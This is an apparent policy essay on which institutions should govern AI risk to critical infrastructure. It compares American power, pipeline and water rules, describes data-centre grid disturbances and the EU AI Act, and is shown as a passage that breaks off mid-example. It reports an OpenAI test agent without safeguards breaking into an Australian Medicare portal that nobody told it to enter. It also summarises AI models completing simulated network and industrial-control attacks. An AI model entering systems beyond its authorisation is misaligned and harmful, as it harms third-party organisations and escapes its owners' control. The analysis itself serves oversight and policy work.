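# Who should handle AI-driven risk to critical infrastructure: regulators, export controls, arms control or standards bodies

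## What the risk is, and the four kinds of institution that could handle it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, health and communications. The legal lists differ by country; the American one has 16 sectors, including financial services. The companies and public bodies that run these systems, their operators, have begun to rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and attackers use it to look for ways in. In 2026, AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one, got into outside computer systems that nobody had told them to enter.

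Governments have at least four established ways of dealing with a dangerous technology, and each could apply to AI that threatens critical infrastructure. Regulators make binding rules for companies. Export-control authorities decide what may go abroad. Diplomats negotiate arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit weapons or their use. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that engineers work to. These four tracks differ in whom they can reach and what they can compel, so the choice between them depends first on what can go wrong.

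### What can go wrong

An infrastructure operator has office computers for email, billing and records. It also has operational technology (OT), which is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A billing system failure makes bills go out late, but a wrong command sent to a breaker can cut power to a district.

Operators once kept much of this equipment off outside networks. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) write that connecting it let operators run plants remotely but also gave attackers new ways in, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern. In 2024 they found no explicit example of generative AI (the kind behind chatbots) in operational technology (OT), partly because operators feared errors in equipment that must not fail.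 In December 2025, however, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its allied counterparts described a growing use of language models and agents in OT, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT*.

The US Department of Homeland Security sorted the dangers into three kinds in a voluntary framework, which Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) dates to 14 November 2024. Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure* lists the three as attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation.

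In an attack that uses AI, an intruder might have a model map a water company's network and suggest where to break in. Crichton and colleagues point out that infrastructure already had capable enemies, including states, and that adding AI does not by itself create a new threat. But it does let less skilled people attempt attacks. In an attack on an AI system, the target is the operator's own software. Someone might, for example, feed false readings to the model that forecasts demand on a power grid, so that staff prepare for the wrong level of demand. A failure of design or implementation can happen without an attacker. The same forecasting model, trained on ten mild winters, could misjudge demand during a hard frost.

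Events in 2026 justify adding a fourth kind of risk, in which an agent enters someone else's system without authorisation while doing a task that the agent's owner considered harmless. This needs its own category because the harm falls on an organisation that never bought or installed the agent and may not know it exists, so advice on careful implementation cannot help it. The incident could also be classed as a failure of design, since the developer (the company that trains and releases a model) failed to keep the agent within bounds.

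### How capable the attacking models are

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

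In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to infrastructure because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It is the shorter of the two, with seven steps according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so the test showed little about what it could do with industrial equipment. By May a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous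 AI cyber capability advancing?* There was no new product launch in between, so an institution that checks models only at launch could miss this kind of improvement.

These results are weaker evidence about attacks on live plants than the success rates suggest. In both ranges the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real plant also has protections that a seven-step range can hardly reproduce, such as staff who notice that a pump sounds wrong, manual overrides, and safety devices that act whatever the control software commands. An attacker with administrative control of a network would still have more to do to cause a blackout. However, many live plants run old equipment with poor security, and the simulation may make those plants look better defended than they are.

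AISI's later work answers part of the objection about weak defences. Its cyber range "Zero Energy" has proper security controls and no deliberately planted way in, yet two OpenAI models beat it in results published at the start of December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Reports differ on how long it needed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, while The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five.

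Zero Energy is an office network, though, so the result is relevant to how an attacker might reach a plant, but AISI did not test the plant itself. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there was again no human security team, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. AISI nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing budget or a human partner could improve on them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a middle position that seems about right. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real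 ones.

The closest thing to a test on a plant comes from Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cyber defence and so has an interest in the result. It built a laboratory copy of a factory with real controllers and sensors, then had frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) attack it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models reached all eight goals. In one run a model went from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in the last test a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action. They mostly used methods that a skilled engineer would know, but they saved time.

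There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The security company Dragos reported in May 2026 that an intruder in Mexican government networks had used commercial AI, which identified a water-management system as a route towards operational technology (OT). Dragos saw no sign that the intruder reached the controls. Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

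### The agent in the Medicare portal

The fourth kind of risk has a documented case. OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent without the safeguards of the company's public models researched public spending on medicine. In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account, drawing on documents that the government tabled in parliament in November.

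The damage was small. The agent read some of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The portal was an old, standalone system for aggregate statistics, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Most definitions of critical infrastructure include health, but this portal hardly qualified, because a week-long outage would only have delayed some researchers' access to statistics. The case is evidence that an agent can cross a boundary unasked, but not that one has endangered a hospital.

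The time it took anyone to find out is more worrying. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own systems had missed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the inquiry would ask why.

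Australia also asked whether anyone had broken the law. Its criminal code prohibits computer intrusion, but a prosecutor would normally look for a person who meant to intrude, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". The government has since chosen to regulate. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that it accepted every recommendation of a rapid review and plans a bill in 2027 that would make immediate reporting of such incidents mandatory and create a regulator able to test models and impose penalties. Until the bill passes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

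### The four tracks

Security analysts often write risk as a product, and Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the formula to AI:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weak points they could use, and consequence is the resulting damage. Nobody can reliably put numbers on these factors for a power grid, but separating them is a useful reminder that an institution can work on any one of them. Rules for operators lower vulnerability, and they can also lower consequence if they require backups and recovery plans. Export licences, treaties and rules for developers aim to reduce the threat. The Federation adds that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur with very autonomous systems, because weak oversight of an AI system could turn the system itself into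 the threat. The Medicare agent is a small example of this blurring.

A regulator gets its authority from statute and can bind those whom the legislature has put under its supervision. It enforces its rules with inspections, fines, the withdrawal of licences and, as a last resort, orders to stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies airliner designs, and in March 2019 it grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes had killed 346 people. But the agency had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft better than its inspectors did. For AI in infrastructure, a legislature can put the operator, the developer or both under supervision, though supervising an operator is very different from supervising a developer.

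Export controls require exporters to obtain a licence before transferring goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. In the United States, Congress established these controls by statute for national security and foreign policy purposes, and gave the executive wide freedom to change the list of controlled items at short notice. Officials enforce the controls by refusing licences, and prosecutors by bringing charges. In 2007 ITT, which made night-vision equipment for the American military, pleaded guilty to sending technical data abroad without a licence and agreed to pay $100 million. Because export controls govern only transfers to foreign recipients, they put no duty on a water company and do not cover a domestic customer who buys an item and misuses it within the country.

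Arms control agreements bind only the states that consent to them. They affect companies indirectly, through the laws each state passes to comply. Some treaties provide for inspections, but the rest rely on little more than reciprocity, diplomatic pressure and sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is among the strongest such agreements. Its inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. However, Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the treaty's own organisation later found that the Syrian air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Rival states that cannot agree on limits sometimes adopt confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, is the classic example.

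A standards body cannot force anyone to follow its standards. Its authority rests on the expertise of its committees and an industry's willingness to follow them. Enforcement has to come from customers who write the standard into contracts, insurers who ask for it, or legislatures that adopt it. In the United States, for example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises the National Electrical Code every three years. It cannot fine an electrician, but states and cities have written the code into their building laws, so a local inspector can refuse to pass wiring that violates it.

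### Six questions for every case

The Federation of American Scientists recommends five questions for any AI policy proposal. The first is whom the proposal treats as the relevant actor (people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves), and the last is whether evidence will arrive in time to change course. These questions help identify assumptions about the danger, but comparing institutions also requires questions about the institutions themselves. Six such questions apply to each track wherever a government has tried it.

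1. Whom can it bind? In the Medicare case the operator was Australian and the developer American. Tougher security rules for Services Australia might have kept the agent out, but they would have put no duty on OpenAI.

2. On what authority does it act? A statute, a treaty, an executive order and a committee's reputation differ in how well they survive a lawsuit or a change of government.

3. How fast can it act? In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and later models beat that trend. Over a rule-making process of two years, that rate would mean about five doublings, or a more than thirtyfold increase. AISI warns that the fit is no forecast and rests on narrow tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide. Haigh, citing AISI, adds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters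 anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, trail the frontier by four to six months.

4. What expertise does it have? The subject needs people who understand AI models and people who understand pumps, and few organisations employ both. Even the specialists get surprised. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

5. How does anyone check compliance? Australia learned of the Medicare break-in because OpenAI searched its own records and then chose to report it. A rule that depends on such a disclosure is weaker than it reads.

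6. What does it cost others? The model that finds a weakness for an attacker can find it for the defender, so a restriction may disarm both. Compliance also costs money, and Crichton and colleagues found large gaps in resources between operators, even within one sector. A requirement that a big power company barely notices could take up most of what a small-town waterworks has to spend on security.

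## Power, pipelines and water: mandatory rules for American operators

American infrastructure operators face very different rules depending on what they supply. A power company can owe more than a million dollars a day for breaking a cybersecurity standard. Pipeline companies have been under binding security directives since 2021. Water utilities have hardly any binding cybersecurity rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to introduce some in 2023 but gave up within eight months. Officials wrote almost none of these rules with AI in mind, but the rules affect how well defended a plant is against AI-assisted intruders. The three sectors make a useful comparison because the same federal government tried to regulate each of them.

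### How power standards became law

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its transmission lines. A software fault had also disabled the alarms in its control room, and for more than an hour the staff did not know anything was wrong. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which utilities had founded in 1968. NERC could not punish anyone because its standards were voluntary. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

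Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, an expert organisation writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, approves them. FERC gave the job of writing the standards to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009 after the aluminium company Alcoa challenged it. The first standards became enforceable in June 2007, almost four years after the August 2003 blackout.

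Section 215 explicitly mentions cybersecurity, so reliability standards can clearly cover hacking. It applies to every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable. That includes city-owned utilities, which FERC otherwise mostly does not regulate. Congress excluded local distribution, the lower-voltage wires that run down streets, and this exclusion matters a great deal for small utilities.

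### From a request to a fine

A NERC standard starts as a written request. If NERC's standards committee accepts it, a team of mostly industry engineers writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Then the industry votes. NERC has traditionally required a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no group, such as the big transmission owners, can pass a standard alone.

If the draft passes, NERC's board adopts it and NERC asks FERC for approval. FERC can approve the standard or send it back with reasons, but it cannot rewrite it. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a specific problem by a set date, as it did for data centres in *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). So the companies that must obey a standard do most of the drafting.

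Six regional bodies audit companies on NERC's behalf, and companies report many violations themselves. NERC sends FERC a formal notice of each penalty, which takes effect after 30 days unless FERC takes up the case. Congress set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $1.58 million by 2025. Most penalties are far lower. In 2019, a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay one of the largest penalties, $10 million for 127 violations of the cyber standards.

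The procedure is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard that would make operators monitor traffic inside their own control networks, because an intruder who got past the outer defences could otherwise move around unseen. NERC filed the standard in June 2024 and FERC approved it in June 2025. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, five years and nine months after the order, and the other sites it covers have until October 2030. An earlier standard on supplier security took a little over four years from order to enforcement, from July 2016 to October 2020.

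These waits are long, given AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles within months. A faster rule-making process would remove less than half of the delay, because drafting and approval took about 29 of the 69 months. The other 40 or so are for operators to buy equipment, install it and train people to read its output. NERC is meanwhile extending the standard to more equipment, and the extension was listed for adoption on the agenda for its mid-year board meeting (NERC, 2026).

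Standards already in force also have a problem with pace. Operators of the more important systems must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, and then have up to 35 more days to install a patch or write a plan for managing without it. That schedule was demanding when attackers took weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but it looks less so if a model can do the same work overnight. But the duty applies whatever tools the attacker uses, so FERC did not need a new AI law to require patching.

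### AI in the control room

NERC's cyber standards apply to a device if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that could open breakers would meet this test, and the operator would have to apply the same access controls and patching as for any other control software. An AI system that forecasts demand probably would not, even though its mistakes could leave the grid short of generation. Ordinary forecasting software raises the same problem, but it will become more serious if staff come to rely on AI models for planning, because the standards control who can access a system and do little to ensure that its advice is sound.

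NERC has issued little on AI that is binding. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is advisory, like the voluntary AI guidance that federal agencies give operators, and auditors do not check companies against it.

FERC has been more direct about AI in electricity trading. Its enforcement office published its first guidance on the subject in November 2026. According to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), FERC will hold a company responsible for manipulative trades even if AI software directed them, and it advises firms to test and audit AI-generated strategies. This position is clearer than Australia's was when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. However, the guidance covers markets, and there is no equivalent yet for an AI system that gives a control room bad advice.

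### Data centres that drop off the grid

AI can also endanger the grid simply by using a lot of electricity in one place, without hacking or bad advice. The best-documented case is from 10 July 2024, and NERC's *Incident Review* reconstructs it to the millisecond.

At about 7 p.m., a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Such faults are routine. Protective equipment cut off the line within a fraction of a second, then tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lowered the local voltage for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

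Nearby data centres responded to these dips by switching to their own batteries and generators. Many had a control that counts disturbances, typically set so that three within a minute move the whole building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. All of it was data-centre load, and the utility had disconnected none of it.

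A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation, so frequency and voltage rise. In this event, frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators switched off some equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC concluded that the event caused no significant operating trouble. Its review gives the location only as the eastern grid, but PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, places the event in the territory of Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia.

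There is little basis for calling this an AI incident, because NERC does not say how much of the load was running AI, and in 2024 most of it was probably ordinary cloud computing. AI matters here mainly because it is driving the growth of data centres. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM expects its peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres.

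The losses have grown. Dominion's territory lost about another 1,500 MW in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, and PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW. One group of data centres disconnected when the line failed, which raised the voltage and caused a second group, of about 1,100 MW, to disconnect too. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30, and reports no significant effect on reliability. The second disconnection is still worrying because it was a reaction to other data centres leaving the grid.

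POWER Magazine explains that data centres set their controls cautiously because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while a crashed server rack costs a great deal. Switching early is rational for the owner, who gets the benefit, but everyone else on the grid carries the risk. This is a standard reason for regulation, since a data centre that stayed connected longer would take a risk mostly for the benefit of other grid users.

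NERC nevertheless began with advice. It sent utilities a set of recommendations in September 2025, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest grade of alert, for only the third time in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions, including better computer models of data centres and recorders that capture how they behave during a fault. Utilities had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but they did not have to carry out the actions and NERC would not penalise them if they didn't. The alert also placed no duty on the data centres, which were not registered with NERC.

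On 16 July 2026, six days before the biggest loss, FERC then ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. It wrote that the problem needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, as saying that NERC's proposed schedule was "not optional".

NERC moved faster than usual. The formal request dates from February 2026, and the drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The process took about nine months from request to submission, so NERC standards don't have to take years, as the network-monitoring standard did.

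In May NERC planned to register data centres that draw 20 MW or more and connect at 60 kilovolts. It then revised its registration rules after comments on the first version. By October the threshold was 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). There may be good engineering reasons for the higher threshold, but someone designing a rule for AI should expect its scope to narrow in the same way when an industry helps to write its own standards.

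The first three standards also do not specify how large a voltage dip data centres must tolerate before disconnecting, although such disconnections caused the trouble in 2024 and 2026. The standards, listed in a NERC notice (2026), cover data for planning studies, communication with grid operators, and the coordination and recording of protective equipment. PJM expects NERC to set a voltage-dip requirement in 2027 and has asked FERC to approve a PJM version in the meantime.

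Once FERC approves the standards, some AI companies will come under section 215 for the first time, as electricity customers. NERC will be able to ask how a data center reacts to a voltage dip, but it will have no authority over the models running inside.

### Pipelines after Colonial

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, as Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* recounts. The pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The attackers had not reached the equipment that moves the fuel, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, and drivers queued at petrol stations. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

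The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security. Until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines and a small staff. Congress's auditors had found in 2018 that the number of staff in its pipeline security branch had ranged from 1 to 14 since 2010.

But a law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 lets the TSA issue security directives without the usual public comment if it decides that transport security needs immediate protection. The TSA issued its first directive within three weeks of the ransomware attack. It required operators of the most important pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents within 12 hours, a limit the TSA later relaxed to 24. A second directive in July 2021 ordered specific technical measures.

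Operators complained that the TSA's second directive borrowed measures from office computing that could disrupt industrial equipment, and that its deadlines were unrealistic. A year later the TSA rewrote it to set outcomes, such as keeping office and control networks apart so that one can run if the other fails. Each company now proposes how to achieve those outcomes in a plan that the TSA must approve. The new version looks like the better rule, but the original gave pipeline companies a reason to negotiate.

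An emergency power has limits as a permanent basis for regulation. The TSA has had to renew the directives repeatedly, and each renewal is harder to justify as urgent. The agency proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The pipeline approach is attractive for AI because it is the only one of the three that produced a binding duty in less time than it takes to develop a new generation of AI models. The risk is that people who do not know the equipment will write the first version of the rules.

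### Water and the memorandum that failed

The water sector had an unclear warning in February 2021, when someone appeared to have raised the level of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. A staff member noticed and reversed the change. The Mercatus Center presents the incident as an attack, but in 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. Better evidence of hostile interest came in late 2023, when hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into equipment at several American water utilities.

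The EPA tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems in a memorandum to the states on 3 March 2023. State inspectors already checked the systems' wells, pumps and treatment equipment every few years. The EPA told the states that, under existing rules, these inspections also had to cover the cybersecurity of any operational technology (OT) in use, and that the states had to make utilities correct serious weaknesses.

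Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the EPA's memorandum in a federal appeals court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public comment the law requires for new rules, and that Congress had already chosen a lighter approach. Since 2018, systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The EPA answered that it had only interpreted its existing rules. In July the court suspended the memorandum while the case continued, and in October the EPA withdrew it.

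The EPA lost its quicker route to regulation, but the court never decided who was right. Its suspension suggests that the judges took the challenge seriously, but they gave no detailed reasons, so the case does not establish that the EPA lacks authority over water cybersecurity.

### Why authority held in two sectors

| | Power | Pipelines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 215, which Congress wrote for this purpose | Emergency power in a 2001 law | EPA's reading of its inspection rules |
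| Who drafts | Industry teams under NERC | TSA | EPA, with states inspecting |
| From crisis to first binding duty | Almost four years | Three weeks | Court suspended it after four months |
| Coverage | Large generation, transmission and control centres | About 100 critical pipeline operators | About 150,000 public water systems |

The industry's help in writing the power rules surely reduced resistance to them, but it can't fully explain why they survived. The TSA wrote the pipeline directives almost alone and kept them in force even though they annoyed the industry. Power and pipelines both have a statute that clearly assigns responsibility for regulating security, while the EPA had to interpret rules about pumps and wells as covering cybersecurity.

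The EPA's dependence on state governments to carry out the inspections made its problems worse, because states have both the lawyers and the political reasons to resist Washington. The TSA, by contrast, dealt directly with a small number of pipeline companies that had just seen one of their peers lose control of a nationally televised crisis.

A full rule-making with public comment might have spared the EPA the procedural argument, but not the argument about the 2018 law. The EPA would find that second argument even harder to win today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that reinterprets an old law to cover AI can therefore expect to lose some of the resulting court cases.

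Congress could instead pass one rule on AI for all critical infrastructure. The Mercatus Center objects that the legal category is far too broad for this, since its 16 sectors include casinos, cosmetics makers and office buildings. Officials drew the boundaries broadly because they wanted many industries to share information about threats, and being on a mailing list places little burden on a company. The criticism seems fair. Section 215 works partly because NERC keeps a register with thresholds in megawatts and kilovolts, so a company can tell whether the rules apply to it. But the objection is a reason to draw the boundary carefully, and it does little to show that water utilities should stay outside it.

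The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that fought the memorandum, has since backed a version of the NERC model for water, in which an industry body would write cybersecurity standards and the EPA would approve them. In 2024, members of Congress introduced a bill to create such a body. So at least part of the industry objected more to how the EPA regulated and who would write the rules than to binding rules themselves.

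### Utilities without money or staff

A harder objection, whatever the legal basis, is that many utilities are so small that they have nobody to carry out a mandate. Roughly four in five American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and some power companies are in the same position. In an interview reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, then acting undersecretary of energy, described municipal utilities in rural areas "where you have one person working on IT" and said that some of them supply military bases.

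On 5 May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published CI Fortify, guidance advising operators to plan for a conflict in which attackers are already inside their control systems and outside help does not come. Under the guidance, operators should be able to disconnect their operational technology from business networks and suppliers and keep running safely "for weeks to months". If that fails, they should be able to replace equipment or switch to manual operation. These measures are advice, and CISA has no general power to fine a utility that ignores them, although JP Castellanos, who works for a security company, calls them requirements in POWER Magazine.

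Isolation on this scale is close to impossible for a utility with one IT employee unless it gets help. The utility first has to find every outside connection, and Castellanos says most utilities have more of them than they think. Then it needs people who can run pumps or substations by hand, around the clock, for weeks. Requiring this by law would mostly turn honest utilities into violators. CISA offers assessments, but it is prioritizing infrastructure that the military depends on.

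Money is part of the problem, especially for small utilities. If a security programme costs $100,000 a year, a utility with a million customers can cover it with ten cents from each, while a town with 1,000 customers needs $100 from each.

But some useful measures are cheap, such as adding the second login step that Colonial lacked or changing a factory-set password on a pump controller. A mandate limited to such measures could help even a very poor utility, and it would stop some of the attacks that AI makes easier for unskilled people.

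Larger operators have a weaker excuse. Most of the companies that lacked proper procedures for data-centre loads in 2025 were transmission utilities and grid planners, which have engineers and steady revenue. NERC had told them what to do, and many had not done it. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic staff member on the House Homeland Security Committee, offers a plausible reason why security loses out in public budgets. "It is hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses," she said at a panel that MeriTalk covered in December 2026. A legal duty would help a utility manager justify security spending to a town council that could buy a new fire engine instead.

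In 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September, all above the 3,300-person threshold, were violating the 2018 law in some way. Some had never changed their default passwords. Supporters of mandates can argue that the EPA had barely enforced the law, and opponents can argue that the utilities could not cope with even a light duty. The inspections do not settle the dispute, and both sides are probably right about different utilities.

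The power standards have a good record, but it comes mostly from larger operators. NERC's thresholds leave out most small distribution companies, and its cyber standards are lightest for the sites with the smallest effect on the grid. Regulators have therefore never had to make a one-person IT department comply with a full set of cyber rules under Section 215. The law largely doesn't cover the municipal utilities that worry Fitzsimmons, even those that supply military bases.

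Federal help for them has so far consisted mostly of information and technology. The Energy Department shares intelligence with utilities and helps them test equipment. Andrew McClure, who runs its cybersecurity office, told MeriTalk in September 2026 that AI was among the top three priorities across the office's 32 programmes and that he wanted to get new tools into the field faster. Better tools may let one person do the work of several, but someone at the utility still has to install them, read the warnings and decide, at any hour, whether to disconnect the plant. A small town can seldom afford to hire a second person for that.

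## The EU AI Act: critical infrastructure as a high-risk use

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, whereas the American rules for power and pipelines do little to ensure that an AI system in the control room works properly. Much like older European laws on lifts and toys, the Act requires whoever sells a product to show that it is safe before it goes on the market. Some AI in infrastructure counts as "high-risk" and will have to meet detailed requirements from 2 December 2027. A separate part of the Act covers the general-purpose models on which many AI products run. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce that part since 2 August 2026.

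### How an infrastructure system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk either because it is used in a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, which can include radio equipment or cableways, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Lawmakers included these systems because, according to recital 55, the failure of such a component could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary economic life.

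Most disputes will be about the term "safety component". The EU clarified it in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

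Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment became law, an AI system counts as high-risk in the critical infrastructure category only if it meets two conditions. The system itself must protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop, and its operator must be formally designated as critical by its government under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be in the category at one water company and outside it at another. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), calls this a "narrow gateway". The Commission acknowledges in its general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding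 and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

Point 2 leaves out a good deal of infrastructure. It does not mention hospitals or banks, although other parts of the Act deal with AI in medical devices and credit scoring. The Commission also excludes oil pipelines, hydrogen and AI used for safety in nuclear energy production. Tools used solely for cybersecurity do not count either, so an AI system that monitors a grid's networks for intruders would not be high-risk, even if the operator relied on it heavily.

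### Two tools on one grid

Suppose a regional electricity company, which its government has designated as critical, buys two AI tools. One balances load by moving power between lines so that none overheats. The other turns engineers' inspection notes into maintenance reports.

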